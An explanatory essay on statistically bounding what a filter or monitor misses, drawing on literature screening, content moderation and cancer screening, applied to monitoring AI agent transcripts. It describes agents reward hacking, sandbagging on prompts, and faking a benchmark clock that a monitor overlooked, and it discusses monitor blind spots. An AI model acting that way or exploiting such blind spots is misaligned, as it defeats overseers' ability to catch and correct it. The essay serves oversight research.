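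The same correction applies to published audits. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, two team members read 100 of about 41,000 articles that GPT-4 had excluded and found no mistakes, which gave an upper limit of 4% on wrong exclusions. That limit stays at about 4% if the two readers together would have recognised 97.5% of the relevant articles, as pairs did in the trial, but doubles to 8% if they would have recognised only half.

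Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive the correction by assuming that checkers have at least a probability s of recognising each relevant item, however subtle. The right value of s is hard to find. An average over all relevant items isn't enough, because the filter has already removed the easy ones from the rejected pool.

Suppose a collection has 900 plain relevant items and 100 subtle ones. Checkers recognise 98% of the plain items and 20% of the subtle ones, or about 90% overall. The filter passes on 95% of the plain items and 20% of the subtle ones, so it misses 45 plain and 80 subtle items. If the checkers' mistakes are independent of the filter's within each type, they would recognise about 44 of those 45 and 16 of those 80. So s is only 48% for the missed items, and the corrected bound is 2.5% instead of 1.36%.

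An auditor can estimate s with planted cases, which are known relevant items mixed into the audit sample without the checkers' knowledge. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method of inserting cases as a routine quality check. If checkers recognise 35 of 50 planted cases, as the radiologists did, the best estimate of s is 70%, but s could be as low as 55%. Using 55% raises the 1.22% bound to 2.2%. The bound on s and the bound from the sample are each wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the 2.2% bound holds with 95% confidence.

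Planted cases also make relevant items less rare, which may keep checkers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding known targets, with feedback after each, reduced misses. But when people searched for two kinds of target, misses fell mainly for the kind the researchers added more often. Checkers who keep seeing planted transcripts of agents deleting files may get better at spotting deleted files but not faked test results. Their score on the planted cases would then overstate s for the faked results. The best planted cases are relevant items of several kinds that the filter is known to have rejected.

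Having two people read each item raises s only if they tend to miss different things. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that misses are mostly random in simple searches for a letter among other letters, so a second look often finds the target. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that in an experiment with harder displays, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

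Some relevant items contain too little information for any reader to recognize them as relevant. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which pairs of screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The reviewers later found all 11 in the reference lists of other studies. A filter given the same abstracts would probably have rejected them too, and checkers who read only the abstracts would have agreed with it. For such items s is close to zero, and the correction gives no useful bound. The auditor has to give checkers more information than the filter had, such as the full text of a study, or the files an agent changed in addition to its transcript.

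### When false alarms outnumber real misses

Checkers can also mark irrelevant items as relevant. These errors can only raise an upper bound on misses, so they never make it too low. But they can make an estimate of the number of misses far too high.

Suppose an auditor of the made-up stream samples 30,000 of the 990,000 rejected transcripts, and about three of the sampled transcripts are relevant. If checkers recognise all three but also wrongly mark 1% of the irrelevant transcripts as relevant, they report about 303 misses. Scaled up to the whole pool, this gives an estimate of about 10,000 missed transcripts instead of 100, and an estimated recall of 1% instead of 50%.

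Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't work well, because the auditor would have to know their rate almost exactly. If the auditor subtracted 1% when the true rate was 1.02%, the estimated number of misses would be three times too high. Having a second person reread the 303 marked transcripts works better and adds only 1% to the reading. If the second reader wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about three will remain alongside the three real misses, and the estimate will still be double the true number. Several people can then discuss each of the remaining transcripts.

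The second reader may also reject a real miss. If each reader independently recognises 90% of relevant items, both recognise only 81% of them, so the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.81 instead of 0.9.

False alarms in the passed-on pool make recall look too high. The filter in the example passed on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them relevant. If people wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,900 as relevant, they count 199 relevant transcripts instead of 100. Even if they correctly count the 100 misses, recall then appears to be 67% instead of 50%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a recall guarantee therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as a value for s.

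Real rates can be well above 1%. In the social anxiety review, volunteers kept 695 records, but only 109 were eligible. Abstract screeners are supposed to keep doubtful records, because someone will read the full text later. An audit needs a similar second stage.

### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model could read the whole rejected pool cheaply, and it might recognise more relevant items than people do. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models from 2024 and earlier. The best model found every relevant abstract in a test set of 800, while the best human result was 77.5%. On a realistic collection of 119,695 records, the best set-ups found between 76% and 100% of the relevant records, depending on the review, but fewer than 10% of the records they kept were relevant.

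A model that checks the rejected pool is another filter, and nobody knows its recall on the items the first one missed. If the two models are similar, the second will tend to miss the same items. When the items are transcripts, an agent's written reasoning may also mislead the checking model, as a later section describes. An audit that relies on model labels therefore also needs some human labels to show how far the model's labels can be trusted.

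Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine the two. A model labels every item, and people label a small random sample. With 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant, the estimate is

elusion = average model label in the pool + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

The second term corrects the model's average error. Suppose a second model marks 2% of the 70,000 rejected sentences as relevant. People check a random 1,000 of those sentences and mark 21 as relevant, while the model marked 26 of the same 1,000. The human labels alone give an estimate of 2.1%, or 1,470 missed sentences. But the model marked 2.6% of the sample and only 2% of the pool, which suggests that the sample contained a larger share of relevant sentences than the pool. The combined estimate is 2% + (2.1% − 2.6%) = 1.5%, or about 1,050 missed sentences.

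The estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, but a poor model can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Later versions multiply the model's labels in both terms by a weight, λ (lambda), which is best set to zero if the model is useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

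The method saves more human labels when the model's labels follow the human ones more closely. With a very large pool and the best weight, the fraction of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. The table applies this to a model that recognises 90% of relevant items and wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant ones.

| Share of the rejected pool that is relevant | Human labels saved |
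|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The saving almost disappears in the last row, which matches the made-up stream, because nearly everything the model marks there is a false alarm. To save much reading, the model's false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the share of relevant items, which is one in 10,000. The usual confidence intervals are also large-sample approximations, so they are unreliable when people find only a few relevant items. If the auditor wants a guarantee that holds wherever the misses are, the minimum number of human checks from the earlier theorem still applies, no matter how many labels a model adds.

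*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when users break the method's rules, using house prices and a model's predictions of them. When the same data were used to train the model and to correct it, the model's errors looked smaller than they were, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. The estimates were also biased when the chance that a house's true price was available depended on that price. An audit would have the same problem if checkers skipped transcripts they found hard to judge and those transcripts were relevant more often than the rest.

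Prediction-powered inference also treats the human labels as the truth. If checkers overlook a subtle kind of misbehaviour that the model detects, the correction will count the model's correct labels as errors and remove them from the estimate.

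## What can be done when relevant items are too rare for plain random sampling?

Suppose the filter in the made-up stream had missed only ten relevant transcripts among the 990,000 it rejected. An auditor who checked 3,000 rejected transcripts at random would find none of the ten about 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 256,000. When only a handful of items among millions matter, a random sample of practical size will almost always contain none of them, even if the filter missed them all.

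Auditors can check more items where misses are likely, or plant known relevant items in the stream and see whether the filter passes them on.

### Checking some items more densely than others

Many filters give each item a score and reject those below a threshold. If the scores track relevance, relevant items are more common just below the threshold than far below it. An auditor can divide the rejected items into groups by score, called strata, and check a larger share of the items in the strata near the threshold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that strata could also be based on document category or time period.

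The auditor has to know each item's chance of selection, because a simple count would exaggerate the misses in an uneven sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate corrects for this by giving each find a weight:

estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over the relevant items in the sample

If the auditor checks one in five items in a stratum, each relevant item found there counts as five. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every rejected item has some chance of being checked.

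In the made-up stream, suppose 10,000 of the rejected transcripts lie near the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The auditor, who doesn't know this, divides 5,000 checks as follows.

| | Near the threshold | Far below it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected transcripts | 10,000 | 980,000 |
| Misses among them | 80 | 20 |
| Checks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 327 |
| Misses found, on average | 16 | 0.06 |

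Near the threshold, the auditor finds about 16 misses, and 16 × 5 gives the correct 80. Far below it, the auditor finds no misses in 94% of audits, so the estimate for the whole pool usually stays near 80. In the other 6%, the auditor usually finds one of the 20 misses there, counts it as 327, and gets an estimate of about 400. The estimates average exactly 100 over all possible samples, but few audits would produce a figure close to that.

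The uneven sample is still better than 5,000 checks spread evenly over the pool, which would find no misses 60% of the time. The estimate's typical error (its standard deviation) is about 83 with the uneven sample and 140 with the even one.

Concentrating even more checks near the threshold would find more misses but make the estimate less precise. An estimate is most precise when the share of items checked in each stratum is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the stratum that is relevant. Misses are about 390 times as common near the threshold in this example, so the auditor should check about 20 times as large a share of items there as in the far stratum. About 4,200 of the 5,000 checks would then go to the far stratum, and the typical error would fall to 75.

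An auditor doesn't know p in advance. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum and using the results to divide the remaining checks among the strata. They add one imaginary relevant item and one imaginary irrelevant item to each pilot, so that a stratum still gets some checks even if its pilot turned up no relevant items.

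Their paper concerns a European law that requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which they argue should mean precision and recall. To test their method, they built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments on news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. A language model trained on other comments then scored the ones the filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. Stratifying the sample by these scores reduced by up to half the number of labels needed to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. A worse model would save fewer labels, but it wouldn't bias the estimate, because people judge every sampled comment.

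By the standard formula, a plain random sample needs about 2,250 labels for that precision. It needs about 485,000 when there are 100 misses among 990,000 rejected transcripts. Halving that number would still leave more than 240,000 transcripts to read.

### Why confident errors remain expensive

Uneven sampling helps even less when the auditor wants an upper limit on misses instead of an estimate. Suppose people read all 10,000 transcripts near the threshold and find the 80 misses there. They also check 3,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of those 980,000, or about 980 transcripts, could still be relevant. The filter may therefore have missed as many as 1,060. Since it found 100, the auditor can guarantee a recall of only 9%.

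If the auditor had spread the same 13,000 checks evenly over the rejected pool, they would most likely have found one miss. The upper limit on the total number of misses would then have been about 360, which guarantees a recall of at least 22%. The uneven audit gives a weaker guarantee, even though it found 80 relevant transcripts and an even audit would have found about one.

If the sample contains no misses, the upper limit on the total number of misses is roughly 3 divided by the smallest chance of selection, because all the misses might be among the items the auditor was least likely to check. Raising the chance of selection near the threshold doesn't help find misses far below it. The minimum number of checks that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved necessary for any audit still applies, however the auditor uses the scores.

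An auditor can get a valid bound for a stratified audit by dividing the allowed error rate among the strata, calculating an upper limit for each, and adding up the limits. With many strata, the total is very conservative. If the auditor divided the 980,000 transcripts into ten equal strata, checked 300 in each, and found no misses, the limits would add up to about 17,000 misses. With the same 3,000 checks in a single stratum, the limit would be 980.

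A miss far below the threshold is a confident error, in which the filter gave a relevant item a score typical of harmless ones. Uneven sampling can find misses just below the threshold without people reading many items, but they could also find these by lowering the threshold and reading more. Uneven sampling can't put an upper limit on the number of confident errors unless people read many items, and a filter will make many such errors if it doesn't recognise some kind of misbehaviour at all.

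### How online platforms measure what they miss

Large online platforms have years of practice in sampling for rare items. Their filters remove posts that break the rules, and the platforms want to know how many such posts people still see. Facebook (2021) reported that its proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed posts that its systems found before any user reported them, was over 97%. Facebook added that this rate doesn't show what the company is missing. The rate covers only posts that Facebook eventually found, so it has the same weakness as an audit that labels only passed-on items.

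Facebook relies on prevalence, which it defines as the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples the content people saw and labels it to estimate how much broke the rules. YouTube does the same with a sample of video views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Because prevalence measures the rule-breaking content that remains visible after filtering, it is closer to elusion than to recall.

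Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these figures for the kinds of content whose prevalence changed most:

| Content | Platform | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

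A plain random sample would need about 1.15 million labelled views to place a prevalence between 0.07% and 0.08% with 95% confidence.

Pinterest reduces the number of items it has to label by sampling unevenly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a new sample every day. In the simplest version, an item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. An item with a score of 0.9 is then 90 times as likely to be drawn as an item with the same number of views and a score of 0.01, so it counts for one ninetieth as much in the estimate. When items are drawn with replacement, statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate.

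Over a year, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. A language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, and people check a random sample of its labels. With that many labels, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

Dobi and colleagues warn that daily estimates are imprecise for very rare violations, and that a few heavily weighted items can change them a lot. They suggest larger samples or weekly averages. Their simulation also tests the method under favorable conditions, because the simulated violations had an average risk score of 0.8 and almost none scored below 0.1. The safety model therefore made hardly any confident errors.

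Measured prevalence can also change when neither people's behaviour nor the filter has changed. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. In the same report, Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Meta credits the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. Stricter rules can have a similar effect, as when a tougher policy on gambling slightly raised YouTube's figure in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

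An overseer of AI agents could copy Pinterest's design but would face a harder problem. Violations in Meta's table are 7 to 21 times as common among views as missed transcripts are among rejected transcripts in the made-up stream. Platforms also weight posts by views, so a post nobody sees doesn't count. Transcripts have no audience, so the overseer would need another weight, such as the agent's level of access to important systems.

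### Planting known cases

Planted cases can test both the filter and the people who check a sample. The filter's recall on planted cases is the share of them that it passes on. Suppose an auditor plants 200 transcripts of agents deleting files without permission, and the filter passes on 180. Recall is then 90%, with a lower bound of about 86% at 95% confidence. Nobody has to read any rejected transcripts, because the auditor already knows that the planted ones are relevant.

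Suppose also that 60 of the 100 relevant transcripts the filter found in the real stream show file deletions. If real deletions resemble the planted ones, a recall of 86% means the filter missed about ten more. To rule out more than ten misses by random sampling, the auditor would need to check about 236,000 transcripts and find no misses.

The result holds only for items like those planted. Suppose a filter catches 95% of file deletions but only 20% of faked test results. If nine tenths of the planted cases are deletions, recall on the planted set is 87.5%. If real misbehaviour is half deletions and half faked results, recall on the real cases is 57.5%. An auditor who knew the real proportions could reweight the planted cases to match, but those proportions depend partly on the missed items that the audit is trying to measure. Reporting recall separately for each kind of misbehaviour avoids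 this problem, but gives no information about kinds the auditor didn't think to plant.

Where the auditor inserts the cases also matters, because a transcript added just before the filter tests only the filter and what comes after it. To test whether the logs are complete, someone has to make a real agent misbehave in a safe environment and check whether a transcript reaches the filter.

### Where the known cases come from

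A good test needs many examples of misbehaviour, and naturally occurring ones are hard to find. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents running on 21 models and working on software and research tasks. METR built MALT because it had begun to use monitors in its evaluations without labelled examples to test them on.

METR looked for natural examples in its existing transcripts by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every example found. The search produced 103 cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around a task's rules or ignores them, and 32 in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, or deliberately doing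 badly.

A collection gathered in this way over-represents what is easy to find. An agent that cheats clumsily may get an impossible score or write about its "hack", and METR would notice either. METR would probably miss an agent that cheats just enough to get a believable score and doesn't use any of the search words. METR warns that the frequency of each behaviour in MALT doesn't show how common it is.

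The dataset's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the search may have overlooked. They imply that 171 natural transcripts have some labelled behaviour. Another 8,229 are presumed harmless but unreviewed, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If all of these errors are overlooked behaviour, the search missed about 490 transcripts and found only about a quarter of the total. The reviewed transcripts behind the 6% may not be typical, so the true share could differ.

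To get examples of sandbagging, METR prompted models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sabotage tasks or fail on purpose without getting caught. These prompts produced most of the 1,505 prompted transcripts. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to do this, which would have made them easy to spot, so METR had another model rewrite the reasoning to make the sabotage look like the agent's own idea. It edited the harmless transcripts the same way so that a monitor could not identify the prompted ones by traces of editing. People checked about a hundred edited transcripts and found no wrong edits, but the error rate could still be as high as 3%. METR still says that the prompted examples are often obvious and may not be realistic.

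When METR allowed monitors to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. These were models from 2025, and the 87% figure could be off by about eight points because it is based on only about 100 examples. A 5% false alarm rate would also send people 50,000 of the million transcripts in the made-up stream, five times as many as the filter in that example passes on. A stricter threshold would lower recall. AI companies have also tested monitors on transcripts they constructed, and a later section covers their results and a critique by the research organisation GovAI.

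One miss shows why sampling near the threshold isn't enough. An agent told to speed up a program instead changed the clock that the scoring script used, so that the program seemed to run a thousand times faster. The change was visible in the agent's code, with a comment describing it as a trick. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript 0 out of 10 for suspicion, with the explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers. An auditor who checked mainly the highest-scoring rejected transcripts would probably not have opened this one. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. If nearly every rejected transcript has a score of 0, the auditor can't use the scores to form strata.

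METR considers a strong result on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. Some sandbagging may look exactly like the work of a weaker model, so no single transcript would reveal it.

### Testing variations of known cases

An auditor with few examples can also test the filter on variants of them, such as paraphrases. The auditor must fix the method for generating variants before the test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the resulting guarantees stress-test certificates. They give a limit on the average share of an item's variants that the filter rejects, as well as the limit described earlier on how often a relevant item has at least one rejected variant.

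The two limits can be far apart. Suppose each item has 20 variants and the filter independently rejects each variant 2% of the time. On average, the filter rejects 2% of an item's variants, but 33% of items have at least one rejected variant. The larger figure is more useful if an agent might try several ways of doing the same thing until one goes unnoticed. This figure also grows with the number of variants, so an auditor should report the two together.

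More variants don't provide more independent evidence, because variants of one item tend to succeed or fail together. With 300 items and 20 variants of each, the auditor runs 6,000 tests, but the sample size in the calculation is still 300. To bound the average share, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari draw one random variant of each item and apply the exact binomial bound. If the filter catches all 300, the limit is 1.2%, while using every variant with a more general inequality would give at least 7.8%.

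The certificates cover only variants that the chosen method produces. A filter that catches every paraphrase in the test may still miss a paraphrase that the method didn't generate, or a harmful action that an agent splits into several innocent-looking steps.

As in the direct test of recall, the original items must be a random sample of all relevant items. The natural examples in MALT don't meet this condition, because METR found them by searching for signs of misbehaviour. An auditor could still use them as starting points, but the guarantee would apply only to misbehaviour that the same kind of search would find. If the 300 original items are all file deletions, so are the 6,000 variants, and the test doesn't measure how often the filter misses faked test results.

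## Can a second detector or later events reveal what the filter missed?

Some missed items come to light without anyone checking the rejected pool. For example, an employee may report an agent that deleted a colleague's files, and someone checking the records may then find that the filter had rejected the transcript. The employee is a second detector, a way of finding relevant items that works separately from the filter. A method for counting wild animals uses the overlap between what two detectors find to estimate how many items both missed.

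### Capture–recapture

The Danish marine biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen was the first to use the method, which he applied to estimating a population of plaice. Suppose biologists catch 80 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 20 fish, 16 of them marked. Marked fish make up 80% of the second catch, so they probably make up about 80% of all the fish in the lake, which would then hold about 100.

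The same calculation works for transcripts. If a filter finds n₁ relevant transcripts, staff reports lead to n₂, and m transcripts are in both groups, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The filter found 80 transcripts, staff found 20, and 16 were in both sets, so the estimated total is 100 and the filter's recall is about 80%. Together they found 84 different transcripts, so about 16 remain that neither found.

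The method needs no random reading of rejected transcripts, which is an advantage when relevant items are rare. The 20 reported transcripts replace the random sample of relevant items used in the direct test of recall. But 20 is a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 is wide, from 56% to 94%, which puts the total between 85 and 142.

Some mistakes make the filter look worse than it is. If staff also made five unfounded reports and nobody checked them, n₂ would be 25 and the estimated total would be 125. Staff might not report something they know the filter has flagged. If they left out half of the 16 shared cases for this reason, n₂ would fall to 12 and m to 8, and the estimate would rise to 120.

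### Shared blind spots

A more dangerous error makes the filter look better than it is. Suppose the stream also contains 100 relevant transcripts that neither the filter nor the staff can recognise, perhaps because the agents weakened a safety test in a way that looks like routine maintenance. The three counts are still 80, 20 and 16, so the estimated total is still 100, but the true total is 200 and the filter's recall is 40% rather than the estimated 80%.

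More reports wouldn't reveal the problem. If staff reported 40 transcripts instead of 20, the filter would have found about 32 of them, and the estimate would again be 100. The range around the estimate would be narrower, so the auditor would be more confident in a wrong number.

In less extreme cases, each relevant item has some chance of being found by the filter and some chance of being reported by staff. With many items, the method overstates recall by about

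covariance of the two chances ÷ average chance of a staff report

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. In the example with 200 transcripts, it is 0.04 and the average chance of a report is 0.1, so the gap is 0.04 / 0.1, or 40 percentage points. The gap disappears if one detector is as likely to find hard items as easy ones, even if it finds few of either. A random audit sample has this property by design, but staff reports don't, because employees mostly report what they notice. The next section describes OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports.

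### Chao's estimator

With more than two detectors, the pattern of overlaps gives extra information. If most of the relevant items turned up in only one detector's results, many others probably turned up in none. The statistician Anne Chao expressed this as a formula in 1987. If f₁ is the number of items that exactly one detector found and f₂ the number that exactly two found, then

estimated number missed by all = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

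Bron and colleagues use this formula to decide when reviewers can stop reading a ranked list. They replace the single ranking model with a committee of five members, four that use different learning algorithms and one that picks documents at random. Each member learns only from documents it proposed itself. The system repeatedly picks a random member and takes its next document. If the reviewer has already judged that document for another member, the system gives this member the existing label and moves to the next proposal. One person can therefore do all the reading while the system counts how many members found each relevant document.

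In one simulated review about viruses in farm animals, 120 of 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 decisions, the reviewer had found 92 of them. Of these, 40 had each been found by only one member, 33 by two, 17 by three, and 2 by four. The formula gives 40² ÷ 66, or about 24 missed documents, for a total of 116, with a 95% range of 103 to 145.

To see why the formula works, suppose all relevant documents are equally easy to find and the number of members who find each one follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The shares found by nobody, by one member and by two members are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Squaring the share found by one member and dividing by twice the share found by two gives e^(−λ), the share found by nobody.

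If some documents are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the total on average, because hard documents mostly go unfound and add little to f₁ and f₂. The estimate is then a lower bound, and recall is probably worse than it appears. The lower bound still requires that one committee member finding a document doesn't change another member's chance of finding it. Bron and colleagues argue that their committee meets this condition because its members search independently.

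The Poisson assumption fits a committee of five less well. If all five members had the same chance of finding every document, the formula would overstate the number missed by 25%. Multiplying the estimated number missed by four fifths corrects this, and would lower the estimated total in the example from 116 to 111. Without the correction, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, although large differences in how hard the documents are to find can easily outweigh the 25% overstatement.

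The random member offers only a little protection against blind spots that the other members share. Suppose the virus collection held another 100 relevant documents that the four learning members would never rank highly. After 500 decisions, the random member would have selected about 100 documents, including about four of these. The estimated total would rise from 116 to 125, while the true total would be 220.

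Bron and colleagues tested the method on 94 collections from finished reviews, with 30 different sets of starting documents for each. They tried stopping when estimated recall reached the target, and a cautious version that calculates recall from the upper end of the 95% range. Another variant fits a regression that also uses the counts of documents found by three, four and five members. The table gives the results for 95% recall, with two other rules for comparison.

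| Rule | Share of the collection read | Mean recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao's formula | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao's formula, cautious | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Regression variant | 25% | 88% | 19% |
| Regression variant, cautious | 41% | 95% | 59% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test, without random reading | 82% | 100% | 100% |

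Simulated reviews that used the cautious version of Chao's formula to decide when to stop reached 95% recall on average, but 30% of them fell short. An estimate that tends to be too low leads reviewers to stop too soon, and checking it every ten decisions, as the simulations did, creates more chances to stop on a low estimate. The committee also ranks items less efficiently than a single good model. Even if reviewers had known exactly when to stop, they would have had to read 33% of a collection to reach 95% recall with the committee, compared with 22% with the model behind the last two rows of the table.

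Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row did better than Chao's formula and required about the same amount of reading, although runs of irrelevant items were a poor guide in the tests by Repke and colleagues. Chao's estimate is still useful as a warning. If several different monitors read the same transcripts and many of the relevant ones are found by only one monitor, the overseer has good reason to think there are others that all the monitors missed.

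### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

A missed breast cancer may keep growing until the woman notices a lump. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Researchers count interval cancers as the misses when they calculate the sensitivity, or recall, of screening, so they don't have to reread the images.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The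 model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years. The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
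| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its test but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, and screening found 29% more cancers.

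The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the standard group probably had dozens of cancers that neither screening nor two years of follow-up revealed. Some of them may have grown too slowly to cause symptoms in that time. If the standard group had 420 cancers, its screening found 62% of them instead of 74%.

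We can learn little from the trial about a filter that keeps items from people, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A mammogram with a low score got one reader instead of two, so a radiologist could still find a cancer that the model had scored low.

### When a model clears images on its own

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a model that could clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises them. The model classed 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Separately, two radiologists read all 31,301 without AI, including those the model had cleared.

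The AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. Together they found 252, including 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only standard reading found. The model had cleared 11 of those 24 as low risk. It had passed on the other 13, but the AI strategy still missed them. The model therefore wrongly cleared 4% of the 252 known cancers, and the AI strategy as a whole missed 10%. The AI strategy also called back more women for further tests (5.5%, compared with 4.8% for standard reading).

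Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, so capture–recapture gives a total of 198 × 228 ÷ 174, or about 259. By this estimate, both strategies missed only about seven cancers. At the rate of MASAI's AI group, 31,301 women would have about 49 interval cancers in two years. Two strategies combined should miss fewer cancers than one alone, and the programmes differ, but seven still looks too low. Both strategies rely on radiologists and on the same images, so both are likely to miss a cancer that barely shows on a mammogram.

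*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* provides direct evidence that a model and radiologists can share a blind spot. An update to a commercial model raised the share of screen-detected cancers that received its highest risk score from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed at screening, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

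If a developer tested the newer version only on cancers that radiologists had found, its recall would appear to be 93.5%. In MASAI's standard group, screening found about three cancers for every interval cancer. With that mix, recall would be about 81%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation suggesting that letting a model clear low-risk images could reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 2.7% also leaves out interval cancers.

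A second detector is more informative if it uses different evidence. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI risk scores were high. Some were offered an MRI scan. The researchers then counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, there were 26.1 such cancers per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. MRI probably found many cancers early that radiologists couldn't see on the mammograms. For AI agents, server logs could serve as the second detector.

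### Which misses come to light, and when?

A later harm doesn't always mean that the filter made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. MASAI's AI group also had 82 interval cancers, and screening found 80.5% of all cancers in that group. If the same 31% applied there, about 25 of the interval cancers would have been visible at screening, and screening would have found 93% of the visible cancers. The 93% measures how well readers used the images, but the 80.5% is closer to what matters to the women. An overseer should likewise separate incidents that the filter could have recognised in a transcript from those that left no sign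 there.

Follow-up can also reveal mistakes by the people who review the filter's output. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women in Britain, a model replaced one of two readers, and people settled the disagreements. They corrected many false alarms, but long-term follow-up showed that they had also dismissed the model's warnings about some women who later turned out to have cancer.

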